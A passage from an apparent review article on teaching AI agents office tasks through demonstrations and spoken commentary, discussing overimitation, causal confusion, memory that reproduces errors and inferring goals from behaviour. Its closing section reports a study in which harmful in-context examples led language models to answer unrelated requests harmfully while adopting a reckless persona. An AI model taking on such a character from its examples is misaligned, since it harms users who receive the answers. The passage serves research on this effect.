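| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the features didn't help on average. Demonstrations didn't depend on the teacher's view because a teacher who knew the objects' values could collect the right ones without knowing what they looked like to the learner.

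The employee and her agent usually see the same screen, but they may use different words for what's on it. Suppose she and her colleagues say "the client code" for a field labelled "Reference 2". If she tells the agent to enter the client code, it has to guess which field she means. If she fills in the field while recording, her name for it doesn't matter. She can describe the spending limit in words, because the agent understands "manager" and "200 euros".

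These experiments support demonstrating things that lack a shared name and describing rules that combine several conditions. They are weaker evidence about office work because the rules concerned visible features of objects rather than sequences of actions, and learners couldn't reply to a confusing message. Sumers and colleagues note that teachers of music, cooking, dance and medical procedures demonstrate a great deal even though those fields have large vocabularies.

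### One recording in four formats

Xing and colleagues tested how much demonstrations help an agent with vague and precise requests. They gave 85 Google Slides tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, 43 worded in loose everyday language and 42 with exact specifications. The agent worked either from the request alone or with a recording in one of four formats, all of which contained the same actions.

For example, making a title bold and setting it to 36 points takes seven actions. A flat list numbers them from one to seven. The grouped version puts them under three named subgoals, for selecting the title, applying bold and setting the size. A program forms the groups automatically, for instance by starting a new one when the user clicks in a different part of the interface. The agent tried each task three times in each condition, and the researchers counted it as passed if at least two attempts succeeded.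 These are the results for the vague requests:

| What the agent received besides the request | Tasks passed | Gained / lost compared with no recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | |
| Flat list | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 6 / 2 |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 of 43 (86.0%) | 6 / 2 |
| Actions grouped under subgoals | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | 6 / 0 |
| Groups with conditions and marked parameters | 39 of 43 (90.7%) | 6 / 0 |

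If a recording made no difference, six gains and no losses would be as unlikely as six coin tosses all landing the same way, a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Six gains and two losses would be much less surprising (p = 0.289), so the improvement with the flat list was not statistically significant.

Xing and colleagues conclude that grouped actions beat flat lists, but their direct evidence for this is thin. Across all 85 tasks, switching from a flat list to grouped actions turned three failures into passes and one pass into a failure (p = 0.625 on the same test). The flat list was also enough for all six gains, succeeding in three out of three attempts on each task. One of these tasks was adding contact information to a slide, which the paper uses to illustrate how a flat list can confuse the agent.

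Grouping did make a difference on two other vague tasks, making a title and subtitle consistent and making a slide look professional. Without a recording, the agent completed both every time. With the flat list, it succeeded in none of three attempts at the first and one of three at the second. For the first task, the flat list mixed actions on the title with actions on the subtitle, and the agent confused them. Grouping may therefore do more to keep a confusing recording from misleading the agent than to improve a clear one. That would be reason enough to use it, since it needs no work from the user.

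The recordings seem to have helped mainly with how to do a task. Several of the six gains came from requests with a fairly clear goal, such as adding a question-and-answer slide at the end. When the agent had to add contact information without a recording, it tried to write in a text area that the slide didn't have. By contrast, all 15 attempts to make the body text easier to read failed, with or without a recording.

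The checks also accepted any reasonable change. A title and subtitle counted as consistent if they had the same size and weight, whatever the values. An agent that chose 40 points would pass even if the user had demonstrated 24. The study therefore measures whether the agent completed a task, but gives little evidence of whether the result matched what the user had in mind.

With precise requests, the pass rate was between 85.7 and 88.1 per cent in every condition. With recordings, the agent passed three tasks it had otherwise failed, but failed three or four it had otherwise passed. In two of the tasks, the recording contained coordinates or colours that didn't fit the new case, and the agent failed with every format. A recording has less to add when the request is exact, and details specific to the recorded case can still mislead the agent.

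All these results come from one application and a model several generations old by late 2026. The agent also sent commands directly to Google Slides instead of clicking, so the study doesn't show whether grouping helps an agent find controls on a screen.

### People who could choose to show or tell

*ALLOY* reports a study of people handing web tasks to agents. The system, also called ALLOY, records what a user does in the browser and divides it into subtasks, shown as a diagram. Each subtask has its own agent and a written prompt that the user can edit. Twelve people aged 20 to 24 did three tasks each. For one task they used ALLOY, for another they wrote a prompt for a single agent, and for the third they built a workflow diagram by hand. The table shows how many were satisfied with their first attempt.

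| Task | ALLOY | Prompt | Workflow built by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Collecting news on US visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

*ALLOY* reports that demonstrations gained an advantage as tasks became more complex, and that prompts were competitive on the easy task. But in its counts, prompts did worst on the social media task, which was the easiest, and slightly better than ALLOY on the other two combined (six of eight against five). With only four people for each method and task, neither pattern is reliable.

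On the two harder tasks, people rated their overall experience 6.13 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.00 with prompts, and reported half as much cognitive demand with ALLOY (1.75 against 3.50). They also felt more successful with ALLOY, even though fewer of them were satisfied with their first attempt. So the study is better evidence that people like teaching by demonstration than that it improves agents' work.

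It also doesn't separate the effect of demonstrating from the effect of dividing the work. The prompt went to one agent, while ALLOY and the handmade workflows split the work among several. The handmade workflows involved no demonstration, yet ten of the twelve people were immediately satisfied with them.

The interviews suggest that demonstrations have a benefit that success counts don't measure. Some participants started with only a rough plan but could still demonstrate the task and refine the workflow afterwards. To write a complete prompt, they would have needed to work out the plan first.

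ALLOY's users also combined demonstration and description. To reuse a recorded workflow for a similar task, they typed a sentence about what was different, such as a new destination. All 12 users succeeded within two attempts.

### Dividing the work between words and actions

People leave things out when they try to describe a whole task in words. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) found that rules inferred from people's demonstrations of how objects should be arranged were better than rules the same people wrote in a formal language. Their descriptions in ordinary language were often incomplete too, although the researchers admit that matching ordinary sentences to formal rules involves some judgement.

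Office requests have the same gaps. *Work2Skill* gives the example "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before submitting. A recording can supply many of these details without the employee having to think of them.

A demonstration can't show the decisions behind a person's actions. *Demonstration of PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007) presents a system that learned web tasks from a single demonstration while the user gave a spoken or typed commentary. In one session, a user taught PLOW to find a researcher's publications. He said "Put the author's name here" as he typed a name, and PLOW made the name a parameter. He pointed out one article title, and PLOW tried to find the rest. When it chose wrongly, he told it so and highlighted another title. After he clicked through to the next page of results,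 PLOW asked when it should stop, and he told it to get thirty, a number that his actions on the screen hadn't shown.

The employee could comment on her expense recording in the same way.

| What she does | What she says | What her words add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads taxi-14-march.pdf | "I attach the receipt I'm claiming for." | The file changes each time |
| Types 38 | "This is the total with the tip." | Which number on the receipt to use |
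| Picks "Travel" | "Taxis are travel, but lunches go under Meals." | A rule for a case she isn't showing |
| Clicks "Submit" | "Above 200 euros, I'd ask my manager first." | A step that this expense doesn't need |

Her comments answer two of the four questions the silent recording left open, about the category and the spending limit, which reduces the 16 possible procedures to 4. The agent still doesn't know whether the form of the file name or the order of the steps matters. She can let the agent copy what she did in both cases, since that worked and probably does no harm. Her actions also show which website she uses, where she keeps the scans and which button she clicks, so she doesn't have to describe them.

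SUGILITE matched spoken commands to words on the screen, but a comment like the one about her manager can describe something that never appears there.

### Evidence for combining them

Independent evaluators compared PLOW with three other task-learning systems. Sixteen people trained on all four, then chose from ten new problems and decided which system to use for each. They picked PLOW in more than half of the 55 trials, and the tasks it learned received the highest average score. According to the University of Rochester's *PLOW* page, the commentary accompanying the demonstrations helped the system learn conditions and loops in one short session. This is plausible, but the evaluation compared whole systems, so it can't show how PLOW would have done with silent demonstrations.

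In robotics, *StellaVLA* (2026) compares demonstrations described in words, with named subgoals and movements, with demonstrations shown only as images. Images alone did slightly better than text alone in familiar conditions, but worse than the full version with words, especially on long tasks. *StellaVLA* attributes most of the information that transfers between tasks to the written structure. The subgoal names in Xing and colleagues' grouped recordings are also short descriptions, which may partly explain why they helped.

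When an instruction and a demonstration conflict, the agent needs to know which to follow. *JEDI* (2026) tested this with tasks in which a robot had to handle objects in a certain order. When the instruction didn't mention the order, the robot followed the demonstrated one in 84.1 per cent of attempts. When the instruction gave one order and the demonstrations showed the opposite, it completed the instructed order in 78.8 per cent. The success rates for a comparison system that compressed only the demonstrated actions were 52.2 and 45.0 per cent, respectively.

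When the employee's words and actions conflict, it makes sense for the agent to follow her words about rules. If she says that lunches go under "Meals" but picks "Travel" for one by mistake, the agent should use "Meals". Her actions may be more reliable for details of the screen. If she says "click Send" while she clicks a button labelled "Submit", the recording shows which button works.

Words can also define success. *LegacyWorld* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes instructions for older office software from one screen recording, a written statement of the task's parameters, and an example of the expected response. The recording shows how a person attempts the work, and the written statement determines what counts as a correct result. The employee could define success in one sentence by saying that an expense is finished only when the confirmation page shows the right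 total.

Together, these results give some support to Anthropic's advice to talk while recording, but none of the studies compares the same recording with and without commentary. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a narrated demonstration could establish shared words for what the learner sees, but they did not test this. A direct test would ask an agent to file a 410-euro taxi ride after receiving the employee's recording with sound, and again after receiving it without.

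## How demonstrations mislead

Suppose the employee clicks "Save draft" before "Submit" when she records her taxi receipt, as she does with every form. She may have picked up the habit from an older system that lost people's work, or the form may reject unsaved entries. The expense goes through, so the agent has no obvious reason to leave the step out. Her commentary won't help if she no longer notices the extra click.

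### Copying steps that do nothing

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested how learners treat useless steps in a demonstration. A demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a puzzle box and pushed a tool into the hole beneath it. She then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. The top hole was useless because a barrier inside the box stopped the tool. Learners could see the barrier if the box was clear but not if it was opaque.

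Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland tried both boxes. The table shows the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

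The chimpanzees dropped the useless step once they could see the barrier, and those who started with the clear box mostly left the step out with the opaque one too. The children copied it in every condition. Horner and Whiten had tried to remove any pressure to please the demonstrator by telling each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the reward and leaving the room. They suggest that the children thought the useless steps were intentional, partly because the children had watched them three times before their first attempt. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, children of the same age left out a useless step when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it.

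Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named this behaviour and tried to train children out of it. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), they first taught the children that an adult was unreliable and that they should ignore his unnecessary actions. The children then watched adults use needless steps to get a toy turtle out of a box, and copied the steps anyway. Time pressure and direct warnings often failed to stop the copying too. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children who watch an adult handle an unfamiliar object come to believe that the needless actions are part of how it works. If so, a warning to skip unnecessary steps does little because the children don't know which steps it refers to.

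Other researchers think children copy useless steps because they see them as the proper way to do the task. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) contrast this explanation with the one based on mistaken causal beliefs. Adults copy useless steps too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, visitors to a zoo saw a stranger open a transparent puzzle box once and walk away. Most of them, both children and adults, then repeated the stranger's useless actions, although they didn't know they were in an experiment.

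Both explanations apply to office work. Software resembles the opaque box, since the screen shows a button but not everything the button does. An agent could behave more like the chimpanzees and drop every step that isn't needed to reach the confirmation page. It would then skip "Save draft" if the form doesn't need it, but it would also skip the manager's approval of large expenses, which the company requires even if the form accepts an expense without it.

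Agents show some of the same rigidity. In *Align While Search* (2025), agents had to find an object in a simulated household, with a new layout and target in each run. One agent had been trained on expert runs, and more than half of its failures came when it followed search sequences like those in its training, regardless of what it found in the rooms. Demonstrations given while an agent works can also mislead it, as with the UI-Mate agent that went from five successes on a task to five failures. But unlike Horner and Whiten's experiment, these didn't plant useless steps in a demonstration, so they don't show how often an agent would copy one.

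A team with a test copy of the expense system could find out which steps matter by leaving out one at a time and checking the result. Testing four steps this way would take four runs. If one step matters only when another is missing, the team might need to try every combination, which would take 2⁴ = 16 runs. The team would still have to ask someone which steps the company requires but the software doesn't enforce.

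### Decisions that leave no trace

The opposite problem occurs when the recording leaves out a step that belongs in the procedure. The employee checks several things by eye before she files a receipt, and these checks produce no clicks or keystrokes when the result is the usual one.

| What she checks | What the log contains if all is well | What she does otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the amount above 200 euros? | Nothing | Asks her manager first |
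| Was the ride for work? | Nothing | Doesn't claim it |
| Has she claimed this receipt before? | Nothing, if last month's claims are already on the screen | Closes the form |
| Can the accounts department read the total? | Nothing | Scans the receipt again |

A recording of one run shows one branch of the procedure. If all four checks pass, a careful employee produces the same log as one who never checks anything:

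P(log | she checks) / P(log | she doesn't check) = 1

Suppose an employee mentally checks that each expense is within a limit before submitting it. A log of an expense that passes gives the agent no evidence that she checks, because it would look the same if she didn't, and a hundred more such logs would add nothing. She might pause before clicking "Submit", but she might also pause to answer the phone. Only an expense above the limit can reveal the check. If one expense in 20 is above the limit and she records ordinary receipts at random, she needs 14 recordings for a better than even chance of including one, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is about 51 per cent.

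Some branches of a task are even less likely to be in a recording because they end without the task being finished. For example, an employee who notices that she has already claimed a receipt will close the form, and few people would choose that as a demonstration of how to file an expense.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Not to Imitate*, measured what happens when agents learn only from successes. They extracted skills from successful runs and looked at cases where a skill resembled the new task but called for the wrong tool. Their measure compares the scores that the model gives to its possible next actions:

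m = (score of the best wrong tool) − (score of the right tool or of using none, whichever is higher)

The value m measures how strongly the model prefers the wrong tool, and each additional point multiplies the odds of that tool by about 2.7. Without any skills in the prompt, m was 7.31, so the model already preferred the wrong tool in these cases. With two skills, m rose to 10.71, which multiplied the odds of the wrong tool by about 30. Lin and colleagues call this effect the "Skill Imitation Trap".

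The researchers' remedy adds four fields to each skill: when it applies, signs of risk, what to avoid, and how to recover from an error. Where possible, the system uses failed runs to fill in the last three. With these fields, m fell to 2.26 but stayed above zero, meaning that the model still leaned towards the wrong tool before it had any feedback. This preference rose again when the researchers blocked the model's attention to the fields, so the model had been using their content.

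Skills from successes still helped on average, which makes this failure easy to miss. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, they raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 62.5 to 66.1 per cent, and adding the extra fields raised it to 76.2. With the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the same kind of skills improved the overall score on another benchmark, BFCL, but lowered the score on tasks with a missing parameter from 44.5 to 40.0 per cent. Adding the extra fields brought that score back to 44.0.

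For the expense skill, the employee could fill in such fields herself if someone prompted her. The agent can ask an open question, such as "What would have stopped you from clicking 'Submit'?", without already suspecting a spending limit. This question may also be easier to answer than a request for all her rules, because it is about one moment she has just been through.

### Learning the wrong cue

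Even when the relevant information is on the screen, an agent may base its decision on something else that happens to be there. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while a bowl is always next to the cup. The robot can learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will grasp the cup correctly until someone moves the bowl. The film and restaurant reviews described earlier, where sentiment and subject always went together, had the same flaw.

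A demonstrator's own actions can also create false cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two neural networks learn to drive by copying a human driver. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well on recorded drives, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

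Some invented numbers show why this mistake looks good during training. Suppose a recording has 1,000 video frames, and the driver brakes ten times for ten frames each. The light in each frame shows whether she was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" misses the first frame of each stop and brakes one frame too long at the end, so it makes 20 errors and is right 98 per cent of the time. But when the network drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, the light stays off, and it never brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) calls this the latching problem, because the learner latches on to its own past behaviour.

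The light predicts braking but doesn't cause it. In these numbers, the driver brakes in 90 per cent of frames with the light on. If an experimenter rewired the light and switched it on at random, she would brake in about 10 per cent of those frames, the same as in the recording as a whole. In the notation of causal inference, the network has learned

p(brake | light on) = 0.9, when it needed p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1

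where "do" means that someone sets the light from outside. During training the difference doesn't matter, because the driver controls the car and the light always follows her foot. Once the network controls the car, its own actions determine the light.

Giving a learner more information can make imitation worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in five simple control tasks and video games by letting learners also see the demonstrator's previous action. Learners that saw this action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted the demonstrator's moves better but still played worse. The paper also reports results from other researchers, who trained networks in a realistic driving simulator with and without the car's recent path.

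| What the network saw | Error in predicting the recorded driver | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scene and the car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| The scene only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

A developer who chose between the two by their prediction error would pick the worse driver.

An expense form that remembers the last category can mislead an agent in the same way as the brake light. Suppose the employee's history contains eight taxis, then six lunches, then six train tickets. The rule "use the same category as last time" is right for 17 of the 19 receipts after the first, failing only at the first lunch and the first train ticket. If an agent using this rule takes over after a train ticket, it files every later receipt under "Travel". A language model is less likely than a network trained from scratch to file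 lunches under "Travel", but its general knowledge doesn't help it choose between two internal cost codes.

De Haan and colleagues propose testing possible causes instead of just observing them. Each of the n features the learner sees may or may not influence the demonstrator, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train a single network that can act on any of these sets and ignore the other features. The system then tries different sets in the environment, scores the results, and gradually settles on a set that works. On two of the control tasks, it found the true causes in tens of attempts.

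The other option is to ask the demonstrator what she would do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. On the two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the demonstrator about situations the learner gets into. But it didn't work on the video games, which the researchers attribute to agreement with the demonstrator being an imperfect measure of good play.

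Both methods need features that the system can vary separately, and de Haan and colleagues tested the methods only in fairly simple settings. Trying wrong policies is acceptable in Pong but not in a live expense system. One question would be enough to settle the category rule: "If the last expense had been a lunch, would you still file this taxi under 'Travel'?"

### Mistakes that return as evidence

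An agent that saves lessons from its own runs can relearn a mistake after someone has corrected it. Suppose it has concluded from the taxi recording that everything belongs under "Travel", and it files 12 lunches that way before the employee deletes the rule. Those entries are still in her expense history, so if the agent later consults the history to write a better rule, it may arrive at the old one again.

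Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They compared agents that stored records of their runs, rules inferred from those records, or both. Their own method stores only records, writes guidance for each new task when needed, and discards it afterwards. Here are some of the success rates, in per cent, on two benchmarks of text-based tasks.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Records | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
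| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

For Llama-4-Scout, storing both kinds of memory was worse than storing either one alone, and on ScienceWorld it was worse than having no memory. Gemma did best with both, so more memory doesn't always hurt. In the full results, temporary guidance had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Preventing errors from recurring may not explain this result, because the method also learns which kind of guidance to write. The direct evidence that errors are reproduced comes from associations between earlier and later rules.

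Temporary guidance doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a run that followed bad guidance stays in the records. Marking each entry in the expense history as the employee's or the agent's would help. It would also help to keep her original recording, because if a skill replaces it, the agent has nothing to check a suspicious rule against.

A failed action can still serve as an example for the agent that took it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, which tend to repeat a tool call right after an error message. It attributes most of this effect to copying, which favours the failed call because that call is in the model's context and the correct one isn't. Larger models may be less prone to this, but the result suggests describing an error to an agent without quoting the failed action in full.

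### Goals that fit the same actions

An agent could catch many of these mistakes if it knew what the employee wanted, because it could check each step against her goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that behaviour doesn't determine R, even if the person always acts perfectly. For example, an R that gives everything the same value fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another.

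Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain which of these ambiguities matter. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change what the person prefers. Other ambiguities disappear when an agent sees the person in enough different situations. For example, if she takes taxis, she may care about speed or comfort, and her choice on a day when the crowded train is faster would show which.

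People also make mistakes, which creates an ambiguity that further observation can't remove. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R and a planner p, which stands for the way she turns her goals into actions, including all her errors. Her behaviour π is the result:

p(R) = π

The agent sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Here are four explanations for why the employee claimed her 38 euros.

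| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | What an agent should do to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To get her money back | Picks the best action | File the claim by any route that works |
| Nothing | Does the same thing whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To make exactly these clicks | Picks the best action | Repeat the clicks |
| To lose her money | Picks the worst action for her goal | Stop the claim |

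All four predict the recording perfectly. In fact, any goal can fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. So whatever an agent with no further assumptions does, some goal that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the goal, R, and the rule for acting on it, p. Suppose claiming the money is worth 38 to the employee and not claiming it is worth 0. If she picks the larger number, she claims it. Now suppose claiming is worth −38 and she picks the smaller number. She still claims it, and the description is longer by little more than two minus signs.

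The second and third explanations in the table are probably simpler than the true one. A true account of a person has to specify her particular biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, while "she wants to make these clicks" requires only a list of the clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim about simplicity with arguments about human psychology and call it a conjecture. They prove the result about opposite goals for any reasonable programming language.

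Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about people, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's goals from their behavior. People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. In the example, it is enough to assume that people want something from their work, that they rarely care about clicks for their own sake, and that their actions help their goals more often than they harm them. A language model has presumably learned assumptions like these from its training text, so an office agent is unlikely to decide that the employee wants to lose money.

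Modest assumptions work less well for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the form has a button that reads the date from the receipt, but the employee always types the date. She may distrust the button or may never have noticed it. An agent might assume that people usually choose what they prefer, with occasional random slips, so that someone who preferred the button would use it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that such a person would type the date in all of ten recordings is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. After ten such recordings, the agent becomes almost certain that the employee prefers typing, even if she has never noticed the button. Because the agent assumes that errors are random, it mistakes a repeated error for a strong preference, and more recordings make it more confident in the wrong answer.

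The agent could ask the demonstrator what she meant. Her answer would probably settle a question about a date field, but answers aren't a complete solution for difficult matters. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people's accounts of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions.

### Harmful examples with wider effects

Examples can also affect an agent's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (October 2025), Afonin, Andriyanov and colleagues filled the prompts of three advanced language models with harmful answers from one narrow field and then asked about other things. They reported that with 64 examples, between 2 and 17 per cent of the answers were harmful in ways that went beyond the examples, and that with 256 examples the rate reached 58 per cent in the worst case. Earlier research had found a similar effect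 from training models on narrow harmful data, but here the models' weights didn't change.

When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the models justified about two thirds of the harmful answers in their reasoning by taking on a reckless or dangerous character. This fits the idea that a model uses examples to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Careless answers about one subject could come from someone who is careless only about that subject or from someone who is careless about everything. The model's answers about other subjects would change only if it inferred the second kind of writer.

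Few people would put dozens of harmful answers in a prompt on purpose, and with 64 examples most answers remained harmless. An agent that collects its own examples is at greater risk, because bad records can build up in its memory without anyone choosing them. A user who tests such an agent only on the task in the examples would miss the effect, so it helps to try a few unrelated requests too.
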